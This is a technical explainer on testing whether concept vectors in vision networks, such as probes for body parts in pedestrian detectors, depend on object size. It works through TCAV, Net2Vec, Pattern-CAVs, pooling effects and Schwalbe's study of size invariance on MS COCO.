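# Testing whether neural network concept representations depend on nuisance factors such as object size

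## What it means for a concept's representation to depend on object size

A pedestrian detector is a neural network that draws a box around each person in a camera image. People far from the camera cover fewer pixels than people near it, and detectors have long done worse on them. *Too Far to See?* (2017) reports results for the detector MS-CNN on the Caltech Pedestrian Benchmark, a standard set of street scenes. The average miss rate was 3.30% for people at least 80 pixels tall, who stand within about 20 metres of the camera, and 60.51% for everyone smaller. Those figures are old, but engineers still plan around the effect. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) describes an intersection-warning system and includes a measured curve of recall (the share of the people present that the detector finds) against the area of the person's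 box. The system's simulations randomly leave people undetected according to that curve. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) lists small or distant pedestrians among the conditions that a safety test should cover explicitly, along with night, glare and dense crowds.

Miss rates describe only a network's output. An engineer who has to argue that a detector is safe may also want to know what happens inside it, and body parts are a natural place to look because a person usually has legs, arms and a head. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, argues that checking whether a detector behaves plausibly requires access to such parts. If the network represents legs well only at close range, the check fails for distant pedestrians, and the detector itself may lack the evidence it needs to detect them. Schwalbe therefore tested for a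 "safety critical bias towards one size". Schwalbe's later thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), lists invariance to irrelevant properties, such as body size, among the things to verify in a network meant for a car.

Researchers disagree about how much distant objects matter. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that an evaluation should focus primarily on people close to the vehicle, such as someone standing right in front of it. The pedestrian experiments in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) excluded small pedestrians before the search for weak spots, partly because distant people are less urgent for braking and partly because size can correlate so strongly with performance that it would hide every other weakness. The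 second reason is some evidence of how large the effect of size can be.

### Layers, activations and concept vectors

A vision network processes an image in steps called layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the previous layer, typically forms weighted sums of them and applies a simple nonlinear function. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations for that image. In a convolutional layer, they form a grid. Each position corresponds to a patch of the image and holds one number per channel, and a channel responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs in the image. A layer with 28 by 28 positions and 512 channels produces 401,408 numbers for one image. Researchers often pool the activations, reducing the grid to one number per channel by taking the average, sum or maximum across positions. φ(x) denotes the activations of image x, pooled or not, as a list of d numbers.

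None of these numbers comes with a label that says "leg". A concept is a visual property or thing that people have a name for: a texture, a material, a scene, an object or a part of one. Researchers specify it by example, with images that do and do not contain it or with masks that mark the pixels where it appears. They then train a probe, a simple model that predicts the concept from the activations while the network's own weights stay frozen. A linear probe computes

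s(x) = v · φ(x) + b = v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + … + v_dφ_d(x) + b

and predicts that the concept is present when s(x) is high enough. The list of weights v is the concept vector, which other papers call a concept embedding or a concept activation vector (CAV). The product v · φ(x) is the concept's readout. For a part such as a leg, the probe can run at every position of the grid and so produce a map of where the legs are. Methods of fitting v differ, and object size can enter through several of their choices.

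Probes are deliberately simple because a large nonlinear probe could construct "leg" from edges and colours by itself, and its success would then show little about the network. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of what the layer already provides. Its readout measures how far the activations lie along the direction v, so changes perpendicular to v do not affect it. The activations can therefore change a lot when an object grows without changing the readout for "leg".

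### Relative size, resolution and physical size

"Size" can refer to three quantities. Relative object size is the share of the image the object occupies. *On the Scale Invariance in State of the Art CNNs* (Graziani, Lompech and colleagues, 2021) measures it as the area of the object's bounding box divided by the area of the image, so an albatross whose box covers 15% of the photograph has a relative size of 0.15. Image resolution is the number of pixels in the whole image. Physical size is the object's size in metres.

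A formula for the height of a person in pixels ties them together. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, use it for a driving dataset recorded around Grenoble:

h = (f × H × N) / (D × S)

Here f is the focal length of the lens, H the person's physical height, N the number of pixel rows in the image, D the distance to the camera and S the height of the sensor chip. For an adult of 1.75 metres at 50 metres, a 14 mm lens, 480 rows and a sensor 8.16 mm high, h is 28.8 pixels. On their other camera, whose sensor is 5.76 mm high, h is 40.8 pixels. By their account, a car making an emergency stop from about 100 km/h must detect a person from 50 metres away, even with almost no reaction time. Pedestrians under 30 pixels tall are therefore not unusual, and more than 35% of the people annotated in their test data are 29 pixels tall or less.

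Changing one term at a time separates the three quantities. Doubling N to 960 rows increases the resolution and doubles the adult's height to 57.6 pixels, but the adult's relative size is still 6% of the image's height. A child one metre tall, standing about 28.6 metres away, also fills 28.8 of the original 480 rows, so the child and the adult have the same relative size but different physical sizes.

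Network activations reflect more than one of these kinds of size. In *Human EEG and artificial neural networks reveal disentangled representations and processing timelines*, Lu and Golomb (2025) measured how much a network's activations differed between each pair of photographs in a set of 200 showing objects in natural settings. They compared those differences with the differences in size in the image, real-world size and depth, each time holding the other two properties statistically constant. In ResNet, a network trained on images alone, and in CLIP, trained on images with captions, the early layers reflected size in the image and depth, while the late layers mostly reflected real-world size. A finding that "size" appears late in a network may therefore mean that the network separates large kinds of objects, such as cars, from small ones, such as cups. The tests on concept vectors mostly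 concern relative object size, which is what "size" means here when it has no qualifier.

### Nuisance factors, invariance and covariance

A nuisance factor is a property that varies between images but should not change whether the concept is present. The usual examples are size, location and background. A leg, for instance, is present whether it fills a tenth of the picture or a thousandth. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) gives a stricter, statistical definition, in which a variable n is a nuisance for a task y when n affects the image but carries no information about y, in symbols I(y; n) = 0.

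Photograph collections can easily break that condition. Close-up pictures of people tend to cut off the legs, so in a collection with many portraits, a very large person is a sign that no leg is visible. Size then predicts the label "leg" without being part of what "leg" means, so the correlation between them is spurious. In statistics, a spurious correlation usually means one that is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night, which are correlated because both follow the phase of the moon, although changing the tide would not brighten the night. Size can therefore be a nuisance in the everyday sense, because it ought not to matter, but fail the statistical definition, because it is informative about the label in that collection.

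Whether size should matter depends on the task. In medical images taken at a known scale, the size of a tumour, lesion or cell nucleus can decide the diagnosis. Graziani and colleagues began their work because a network that had discarded size information would be a poor starting point for analysing such images.

Two formulas, in the form that Graziani and colleagues give them, describe what may happen to a layer when size changes. Let g be the operation that enlarges the object in an image and leaves everything else as it was. The layer is invariant to g when

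φ(g(x)) = φ(x)

so that the activations are the same before and after. It is covariant with g when

φ(g(x)) = g′(φ(x))

where g′ is an operation on the activations that predicts their change. Many papers call this second property equivariance. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, do so, and so do Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*. Both treat invariance as the special case in which g′ does nothing. Graziani and colleagues keep "equivariance" for the narrower case in which g′ and g are the same operation.

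Lenc and Vedaldi point out that if any g′ were allowed, every network that gives different images different activations would count as covariant, because g′ could recover the image from its activations, enlarge the object, and run the network again. They therefore look for a g′ that is simple, for example linear, and the same for every image. Simplicity matters because the classifiers and filters that come next are largely linear and could not use a complicated relation.

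Schlesinger and colleagues chose to rotate pictures by 90 degrees because doing so loses no information, but shrinking an object to a few pixels destroys detail that no g′ can restore. They also note that researchers usually don't know in advance what g′ should look like in a hidden layer. Lenc and Vedaldi found almost no exact invariance in practice and scored channels by their degree of invariance. A sensible test therefore measures how much the activations change with size and in which directions.

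### Three questions about size

The sentence "the representation depends on size" can stand for any of three claims, each of which answers a different question.

- Can size be read from the activations? The answer is yes if some probe, trained to predict size itself, succeeds on images that it has not seen.
- Does the concept's own readout change with size? Here the vector v for "leg" stays fixed, and the comparison is between v · φ(x) for small legs and for large ones.
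- Does the network's output rely on size? The answer is yes if altering what the activations carry about size, with everything else left alone, would change the detector's score.

If a layer were exactly invariant to size, all three answers would be no, at least for an output computed from that layer alone. Otherwise, knowing one answer is little help in predicting the others. Size may be readable from directions orthogonal to the concept vector, and it may have no effect on later layers.

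Work on spurious cues similarly distinguishes what is present in the data from what a model uses. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a spurious correlation counts as a shortcut only if a model bases its decision on it. The formal set-up of *UNMASK* (2026), which concerns text classifiers, likewise allows for a model that relies on only some of the attributes that correlate with the label in its training data.

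### An example with two units

A layer with two units is small enough to check by hand. It turns each image into a pair of numbers, and the concept is "leg".

| Case | Small leg | Large leg | Concept vector | Readout, small and large | Can size be read? | Does the readout change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (2, 3) | (1, 0) | 2 and 2 | Yes | No |
| B | (2, 1) | (3, 3) | (1, 0) | 2 and 3 | Yes | Yes |
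| C | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 2 and 2 | Yes | No |

In case A, images of other objects give (0, 1) when the object is small and (0, 3) when it is large. The first unit responds to legs and the second to size. The dot product with (1, 0) is 2 for every leg and 0 for everything else, while the dot product with (0, 1) is 1 for small objects and 3 for large ones. Size is therefore fully readable but doesn't affect the readout for "leg". A layer like this would suit a pedestrian detector or a task that requires size.

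The other objects are the same in case B, but a large leg activates the first unit more strongly, so the readout rises from 2 to 3. This causes no error with a threshold of 1, which still accepts every leg and rejects everything else. With a threshold of 2.5, the detector would miss all the small legs, which is the failure that worries engineers in the pedestrian case.

In case C, one unit responds to small legs and the other to large legs, and both stay at zero for other objects. The vector (1, 1) gives a reading of 2 at both sizes, even though a different unit is active at each size. A vector fitted only on small legs would be (1, 0), which gives a reading of 0 on every large leg. Real networks can be structured like case A or case C. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) distinguishes features that are individually invariant, like the first unit in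 case A, from groups of features that change together, like the pair in case C.

All three layers are covariant with size in Lenc and Vedaldi's strong sense, because a fixed linear operation turns each layer's activations for small objects into its activations for large ones. The operation multiplies the second unit by 3 in case A, multiplies the first unit by 1.5 and the second by 3 in case B, and swaps the two units in case C. If M is the operation's matrix, the readout stays the same for every pair of activations exactly when Mᵀv = v. The vector (1, 0) meets this condition in case A, as does (1, 1) in case C. In case B, Mᵀ stretches (1, 0) to (1.5, 0), so the readout grows by half.

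The table has no column for reliance because in each case the network may or may not rely on size, depending on how later layers use the activations. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the two units. In case A, output weights of (1, 0) give a score of 2 for both sizes of leg, so the output does not rely on size. With weights of (1, 1), a small leg scores 3 and a large leg scores 5. A large object of another kind also scores 3, as much as a small leg, so this network treats size as evidence for legs. In case B, the score rises with size under weights of (1, 0) but is 3 for both sizes under (2, −1). In case C, the score is the same for both sizes under (1, 1), but a network with weights of (1, 0) would miss every large leg.

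Whether the readout changes with size depends on the chosen vector as well as the layer. In case B, the vector (2, −1) gives 3 for both small and large legs and −1 or −3 for other objects, so it separates legs perfectly and its readout for them does not change with size. In case A, the vector (2, 1) also separates legs perfectly, giving 5 or 7 for legs and 1 or 3 for other objects, but its readout changes with size. A researcher who fit (2, 1) could report that the network's representation of legs depends on size, even though the unit that responds to legs has the same value for small and large ones.

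## How a concept vector is fitted, and where object size enters

Whether a researcher gets (1, 0) or (2, 1) as the vector for case A depends on the training images and the fitting method. Some methods learn from labels for whole images and others from masks. They also differ in how they combine the grid positions, which matters for size because a large object covers more positions than a small one.

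### A classifier for whole images

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs). To obtain one for "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things (30 were enough in some of the paper's experiments) and a second set of random photographs. The analyst flattens each photograph's grid of activations into one list, with an entry for every channel at every position, and trains a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets. The CAV is the classifier's weight vector v, scaled to length 1. It is perpendicular to the boundary between the sets and points towards the striped side.

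The classifier is usually a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin, or a logistic regression. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, use logistic regression and minimise

L(v, b) = −mean₊ log σ(s(x)) − mean₋ log(1 − σ(s(x)))

Here s(x) is again the probe's score, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns it into a probability, and mean₊ and mean₋ are averages over the images with and without the concept. No term in this loss depends on the concept's position or size, so the fit will use anything that separates the two sets. For example, if striped things fill the frame in the images with the concept and the random photographs show smaller objects, activations that reflect size help lower the loss.

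A classifier usually has plenty of freedom to do this. A layer with 401,408 activations needs 401,408 weights, but Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted most of their vectors on 100 images, 50 with the concept and 50 without. In the ResNet50 layer they probed, a linear classifier could separate the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts. Many different vectors achieve this, and the optimiser determines which one results. Stochastic gradient descent tends towards the vector with the widest margin, while Adam, another common optimiser, produced markedly different vectors in their experiments.

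Flattening also ties the vector to particular positions. Suppose all the training objects were in the middle of a 7 by 7 grid, and v has weight 1 on the nine central cells of one channel and 0 elsewhere. If that channel is 1 where the object is and 0 elsewhere, a large object covering all nine cells gives a readout of 9. A small object covering four of them gives 4, and the same object in a corner gives 0.

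In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied this effect for location. They call a vector spatially dependent if every image with the concept in one place gives a higher readout than every image with it in another, and they found such vectors. A vector can become spatially dependent when the layer's activations differ with location and the training images show the concept more often in one location. Activations in convolutional layers can easily differ with location because they are arranged in a spatial grid. By the same reasoning, if a layer's activations change with object size and the training images show mostly large objects, a vector labelled "striped" can represent "large striped thing" instead.

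### The directional derivative and the TCAV score

Kim and colleagues wanted the vector in order to ask whether a concept influences a prediction. Let h be the network's output for a class, such as "zebra", computed by the later layers from the activations φ(x). The directional derivative measures how fast h rises when the activations move a small step ε along v:

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h(φ(x) + εv) − h(φ(x))] / ε = ∇h(φ(x)) · v

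The gradient ∇h lists how much the output responds to each activation, so S(x) takes one multiplication per activation and a sum. The TCAV score (short for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's images for which the derivative is positive:

TCAV = (number of images x in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in the class)

If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra output for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. The formula uses only the sign of S(x), so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one.

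Any two sets of images will yield a vector, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. This screens out vectors that depend on which random photographs were chosen. It is less effective at screening out vectors that depend on size, because every run uses the same photographs of the concept. If the concept appears large in all of them, the same bias can recur in all 500 runs and the scores can still pass the test.

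Size can also affect the score because S(x) sums over every position in the grid. On a 7 by 7 grid, an object on four cells leaves 45 cells of background, and small contributions from those cells can together outweigh the object's and reverse the sign of S(x).

### Predicting a mask with Net2Vec

A probe that learns from masks receives separate labels for the leg and its surroundings. In *Net2Vec* (2018), Fong and Vedaldi fitted such probes for 682 concepts from Broden, a collection of images whose pixels people have labelled. Their probe is a 1×1 convolution, with one weight per channel and the same weights applied at every position. It works in four steps.

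1. For each channel k, find the threshold T_k that only the highest 0.5% of its activations exceed, across all images and positions. Replace activations above the threshold with 1 and all others with 0.
2. At every position, form the weighted sum of these zeros and ones.
3. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the mask by interpolating between neighbouring values, and apply σ to obtain a probability for each pixel.
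4. Assign to the concept every pixel with a probability above 0.5.

The weights are the concept vector. For a pixel with predicted probability M and true label L, which is 1 inside the concept and 0 outside, the loss is a weighted cross-entropy:

−[α L log M + (1 − α)(1 − L) log(1 − M)]

The weight α equals 1 minus the average share of the image that the concept covers. Without this weight, a probe for a small concept could get a low loss by predicting background everywhere.

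The correction balances the weight of object and background only for objects of average size. If legs cover 1% of the image on average, α is 0.99, and a leg pixel counts 99 times as much as a background pixel. Leg and background have equal total weight in an image where the leg covers 1%. If the leg covers 0.1%, the background has about ten times the total weight of the leg, and if it covers 10%, the leg has eleven times the weight of the background. Images with small legs therefore mostly train the probe to avoid false alarms, and images with large legs mostly train it to recognize legs. The thresholds in the first step also depend more on large objects, which supply more of the activations used to compute T_k. Schwalbe's version of the method drops the thresholds and changes the loss.

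### Grid cells, receptive fields and kernels

The grid limits how small an object a mask probe can find. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell of a 14 by 14 grid covers 16 by 16 pixels, or about 0.5% of the image, and each cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, or about 2%. A leg that covers 1% of the image therefore has an area of about two cells on the finer grid and half a cell on the coarser one.

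Fong and Vedaldi saw the effect of this when they compared networks. GoogLeNet's 7 by 7 layer gave worse masks than VGG16's 14 by 14 layer, but GoogLeNet's 14 by 14 layer gave better ones. For some concepts, their weighted combination did no better than the best single channel. Most of these concepts had few training images or covered less than 1% of the image on average. For the small concepts, training with the size-weighted loss was unstable, particularly in late layers with coarse grids.

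An activation also depends on more of the image than its own cell. The region that can influence it, its receptive field, grows from layer to layer. When the leg is much smaller than the receptive field, the activation at the leg's position also reflects the pavement and the rest of the person. When the leg is much larger, the activation may reflect only a patch of trouser cloth, and a 1×1 kernel cannot combine such patches because it processes one position at a time. Schwalbe notes that the probe may then rely on texture alone, especially for large concepts in layers with fine grids.

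A wider kernel gives the probe more context. Schwalbe matched kernels to the expected size of each body part, measured as a fraction of the person's height: 0.3 by 0.1 for a leg and 0.04 by 0.04 for an eye. On a 28 by 28 grid, the leg kernel is roughly 8 by 3 cells for a person as tall as the image and 4 by 1 for a person half as tall. This works only if the concept's size varies little within the training images. Vectors fitted with kernels of different sizes are also hard to compare. The larger leg kernel has 24 weights per channel and the smaller has 4, and the angle between two vectors is undefined when they have different numbers of entries. In Schwalbe's experiments, the 1×1 kernel was sufficient.

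### The difference between two averages

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, start from the same two sets of images as Kim and colleagues but turn the regression around. A classifier predicts the label from the activations. Their method predicts each activation from the label t, by choosing v and b to minimise the sum over all images of

‖φ(x) − t v − b‖²

The solution is v = cov(φ, t) / var(t). Let t be 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the others, let p be the share of images with the concept, and let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average activations of the two groups. The covariance is then p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋) and the variance of t is p(1 − p), which leaves

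v = μ₊ − μ₋

This vector, called a Pattern-CAV, has no settings to tune, whereas a classifier's vector depends on how strongly the analyst penalises large weights.

If objects in one group tend to be larger than those in the other, the difference between the group averages also reflects size. In case A, legs give (2, 1) when small and (2, 3) when large, and other objects give (0, 1) and (0, 3). If half the objects in each group are large, the averages are (2, 2) and (0, 2), and their difference is (2, 0), which points along the leg unit. If three quarters of the legs but only a quarter of the other objects are large, the averages are (2, 2.5) and (0, 1.5), and the difference is (2, 1), the vector whose readout changes with size. A support vector machine gives a multiple of (1, 0) for both collections, because the widest margin depends on which points occur and not on how often. However, it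 also fails when every leg is large and every other object is small, because both methods then return a multiple of (1, 1).

Pahde and colleagues prove that noise does not shift their vector on average, but the proof assumes the noise is independent of the concept label. Size is not independent of the label "leg" in a collection where legs tend to be large. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues make a related point about counterexamples. If an accompanying feature appears in 99 of 100 images of a concept, the one exception barely changes the average, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit it.

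### Filters and patterns

The case for using averages anyway rests on a distinction from brain research between the weights that extract a signal and the places where the signal is present. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two sensors. The first records a signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best classifier has the weights (1, −1). A surgeon who read those weights as a map of the signal would wrongly conclude that it is also present at the second sensor.

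The same thing can happen in a network layer. Suppose a leg adds 2 only to the first unit, a small object adds 1 to both the first and second units, and a large object adds 3 to both.

| Object | Activations | Readout of (1, −1) | Readout of (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small leg | (3, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Large leg | (5, 3) | 2 | 5 |
| Small other object | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Large other object | (3, 3) | 0 | 3 |

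The vector (1, −1) separates legs from other objects with the widest margin. Its second weight cancels the contribution of size. But at a fixed size, replacing another object with a leg changes the activations by (2, 0), which is in the direction (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal, here (1, −1), a filter, and the direction in which the signal appears in the data, here (1, 0), a pattern.

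They also give a formula that converts a filter w into its pattern a:

a = Σ w / var(w · φ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. For several filters, written as the columns of a matrix W, the formula becomes A = Σ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹, where Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the extracted signals. If the four kinds of object in the table are equally common, the units have variances 2 and 1 and covariance 1. Multiplying Σ by the filter (1, −1) gives (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0). The extracted signal has variance 1, so dividing by the variance gives the pattern (1, 0). The filter and pattern point in the same direction when the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which is unlikely in a real layer.

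A misleading weight can also be positive and larger than the weight on the signal. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel distinguishes them. Within each class, the channels have variances 1.02 and 0.15 and covariance −0.30. The optimal linear classifier then has weights proportional to (1, 2), so the uninformative channel gets twice as much weight. The classifier's output correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second. The formula again returns a pattern proportional to (1, 0).

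The right vector depends on the analyst's purpose. The filter is better for recognising legs because its readout in the table is the same at both sizes, whereas the pattern's readout is 3 for both a small leg and a large object of another kind. Pahde and colleagues agree that classifier weights may be the better choice for deciding whether a concept is present.

The pattern is better than the filter for the directional derivative, because the derivative is supposed to describe a step that adds the concept. Suppose the network's output equals the second unit, so it depends on size but not on legs. The gradient is (0, 1). The derivative along the pattern (1, 0) is correctly 0. The derivative along the filter (1, −1) is negative for every image, so a reader would wrongly conclude that legs lower the output.

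Pahde and colleagues tested this on FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic bird images. They defined each of ten classes by a single part, such as the wing or beak, and randomised the other parts, so that a network had to use the defining part. The TCAV scores should then be far from 0.5. For the networks VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, Pattern-CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while classifier weights gave scores closer to 0.5. On VGG16, noise in the classifier's vector for "wing" outweighed the contribution of the wing itself and made the total negative. For a third network, ResNet18, every method gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible.

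They also compared the vectors with a "true" direction, which they obtained by adding the concept to an image or removing it, then subtracting one version's activations from the other's. The Pattern-CAVs were closer to this direction than the classifier vectors were in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, although the classifiers separated the images better. This comparison somewhat favours Pattern-CAVs, because they are computed as the difference between two averages, which equals the average of such subtractions when the images come in matched pairs. On ordinary photographs, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found less difference between the two kinds of vector. The average cosine similarity between them was surprisingly high, and their visualisations were typically indistinguishable.

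### One weight per channel, and the effect of pooling

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also fitted vectors to masks. Their Segmentation-CAV starts with a separate weight for every channel at every position. At each position p, it adds up the weighted channels,

r_p(x) = Σ_k v_{k,p} φ_{k,p}(x)

and the training minimises the cross-entropy between σ(r_p) and the mask, averaged over all positions and images. Net2Vec enlarges the prediction to the size of the mask, whereas this method shrinks the mask to the size of the grid. A leg much smaller than a cell must then either disappear from the mask or fill a whole cell. All positions count equally in the loss, so an object on 16 cells contributes four times as many positive examples as one on 4 cells. The experiments included only concepts that occupy at least 1% of the image, which is half a cell on a 7 by 7 grid.

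Two other variants combine masks with image labels. A Mixed-CAV averages the classifier's vector and the Segmentation-CAV, and a Joint-CAV minimises a weighted sum of their two losses.

Each of these methods, and the Pattern-CAV too, has a version with one weight per channel, shared by all positions. For a Segmentation-CAV, that gives a mask probe of the same form as Net2Vec's 1×1 convolution. For a classifier it amounts to pooling, because the shared weight can be taken out of the sum over positions:

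v · φ(x) = Σ_k v_k Σ_p φ_{k,p}(x)

The probe now needs only the total of each channel. A layer with 512 channels on a 28 by 28 grid requires 512 weights instead of 401,408, and moving an object no longer changes the output if the activations move with it. Average pooling divides the totals by the number of positions and gives the same vector once it is scaled to length 1. Fong and Vedaldi used average pooling in a second version of their probe, which they fitted to whole images. The nearest neighbours of "dog" were "muzzle" and "paw" among these vectors, but "cat" and "horse" among the vectors fitted to masks.

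Pooling by sum or average makes the readout grow with the object's area. For example, suppose a probe on a 7 by 7 grid assigns an evidence score of 1 to every cell the object covers and 0 to the rest. With average pooling, an object covering 4 cells scores 4/49, or 0.08, and one covering 16 cells scores 16/49, or 0.33. A threshold of 0.2 accepts the large object and misses the small one, although the evidence in each covered cell is identical. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would accept both, but also an image with weak evidence of 0.1 in each of 30 cells, which scores 0.06.

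The same sum can influence which images seem typical of a concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ranked photographs by the cosine similarity between their activations and each vector for "car". The top images for the Segmentation-CAV were close views of shiny bodywork, while those for the classifier's vector were street scenes with much smaller cars. The researchers attribute the difference in car size to the similarity calculation, which adds up contributions from every position.

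Sharing weights across positions also changes the meaning of a directional derivative. A step along the vector now adds the same amount of "leg" to every cell in the grid, including cells that show sky. The derivative therefore measures the effect of adding a faint leg texture to the whole image, rather than one leg of ordinary size.

Under maximum pooling, the objects on 4 and on 16 cells both score 1. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues expect maximum pooling to make a probe invariant to both size and position, but they did not test this. Their reasoning holds only if a small object produces as high a peak as a large one. If an object fills only a quarter of the receptive field and the activation falls in proportion, the maximum is 0.25 instead of 1.

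Maximum pooling can also combine values from different places. Suppose an image contains a small leg with activations (3, 1) and, elsewhere, a large car with activations (3, 3). The filter (1, −1) gives 2 at the leg's position and 0 at the car's, so if we applied the probe at each position and then took the highest readout, it would detect the leg. If we take the maximum of each channel first, we get (3, 3) and a readout of 0, so the probe misses the leg because the car is large.

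## Comparing concept vectors fitted on small and large objects

To test whether a concept vector depends on object size, a researcher can fit one vector on small objects and another on large ones, then compare the two. In case A of the two-unit example, the vectors fitted on small legs and large legs are both (1, 0). In case C, where a different unit responds at each size, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles.

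In 2021, Schwalbe compared concept vectors fitted on human body parts of different sizes and concluded that the networks' representation of body parts is "mostly size invariant". She presents this as the first evaluation of size invariance in the internal representations of convolutional networks. Lenc and Vedaldi had scored individual channels for invariance seven years earlier, but her study appears to be the first to compare concept vectors across sizes. It later became an example application in her thesis on safety evidence for driving, so it matters how well the results support the conclusion. The networks she tested are old, but the test would have the same weaknesses on newer ones.

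### Sorting people by their height in the image

Schwalbe took her photographs from MS COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. Annotators had marked keypoints such as ankles, wrists and eyes on many of the people, but had not recorded anyone's height or distance from the camera. She therefore estimated each person's height in pixels from the distances between keypoints. Archaeologists have linear formulas for estimating a person's height from a single long bone, and drawing manuals give proportions for the face and head. These rules have the form

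h = s × l + c

where l is the length of the body part, h is the person's height, both in metres, and s and c are constants. A photograph gives only the length in pixels, l_px. If height and length shrink by the same factor, the height in pixels is

h_px = s × l_px / (1 − c/h)

Because c is in metres, the formula still needs a real height h, and Schwalbe assumed 1.7 metres for everyone. For example, if s is 2.5 and c is 0.6 for the thigh bone, a thigh 44 pixels long implies a person about 170 pixels tall. A limb that points towards the camera looks shorter than it is, so when several pairs of keypoints gave different heights, she kept the largest. She calls the assumption of standard proportions a major drawback of the method, but found the errors too small to disrupt the sorting into categories.

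| Category | Person's height relative to the image | Height in a 400-pixel image |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.20 to 0.38 | 80 to 152 pixels |
| Middle | 0.38 to 0.71 | 152 to 284 pixels |
| Close | 0.71 to 1.33 | 284 to 532 pixels |
| Very close | 1.33 to 2.50 | 532 to 1,000 pixels |

A value above 1 means part of the body lies outside the picture. Within each category, the tallest person is less than twice as tall as the shortest. The tests used the first three categories, which each had more than 10,000 training examples and 300 test examples of every body part.

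Schwalbe could estimate a height for only about 46% of the annotated people. The rest included crowds and very small people, who have no keypoints in MS COCO. The study therefore provides little evidence about distant pedestrians. Even the "far" category includes only people who are at least a fifth of the image's height. With the 14 mm lens and 8.16 mm sensor from the Grenoble driving dataset, a 1.75-metre adult appears that size at about 15 metres at most. At 50 metres, the same adult would be too small for any category.

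### The networks, the masks and the changes to Net2Vec

Schwalbe probed AlexNet and VGG16, two classifiers trained on ImageNet, and Mask R-CNN, an object detector trained on MS COCO. In the classifiers, she used the convolutional output before every downsampling step except the first. In Mask R-CNN, she used several stages of the main network and of the feature pyramid, a set of feature maps at different resolutions for detecting objects of different sizes. The five concepts were leg, arm, foot, hand and eye.

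MS COCO has no masks for these parts, so she drew them from the keypoints, using a line between joints for each leg or arm and a dot for each foot, hand or eye. The width is 2.5% of the person's estimated height, or of the image's height when no estimate exists. She padded every photograph to a square and resized it to 400 by 400 pixels for Mask R-CNN and 224 by 224 for the classifiers.

Her probe is a version of Net2Vec, the mask probe with one weight per channel. The original settings gave scores below 0.05 for object parts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A probe can reach such a score by marking every pixel as "leg". Schwalbe also found the original method impractical for large networks, because computing its thresholds requires holding the activations of the whole dataset in memory. She dropped the thresholds, which made no noticeable difference to the results. She then compared optimisers,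 batch sizes, learning rates and losses on AlexNet and VGG16. The best combination was the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.0001, batches of 8 images instead of 64, and the Dice loss:

Dice loss = 1 − 2 Σ(L × M) / (ΣL + ΣM)

Here L is the true label of each pixel, M is the predicted probability, and the sums run over all pixels of one image. If a probe marks exactly half of a leg and nothing else, the Dice loss is 1 − 2 × 50/(100 + 50), or 0.33, for a leg of 100 pixels, and the same for a leg of 10,000 pixels. This loss therefore largely removes the imbalance between small and large legs that Net2Vec's weighted cross-entropy causes.

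### Set IoU and its penalty for small objects

Schwalbe scored the predicted masks with set IoU, short for "intersection over union". The score for a set of images is

set IoU = Σᵢ |Lᵢ ∩ Mᵢ| / Σᵢ |Lᵢ ∪ Mᵢ|

where Lᵢ is the true mask of image i, Mᵢ is the predicted mask after thresholding at 0.5, and the bars count pixels. The numerator is the total area on which the two masks agree, and the denominator is the total area that either of them covers. Schwalbe computed the score for each batch of images and took the mean.

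The same boundary error lowers the score more for small objects than for large ones, as she points out. If the true object is a square of 4 by 4 cells and the prediction extends one cell too far on every side, the prediction covers 36 cells and the score is 16/36, or 0.44. The same error around a square of 16 by 16 cells gives 256/324, or 0.79. If the prediction stops one cell short on every side, the scores are 0.25 and 0.77.

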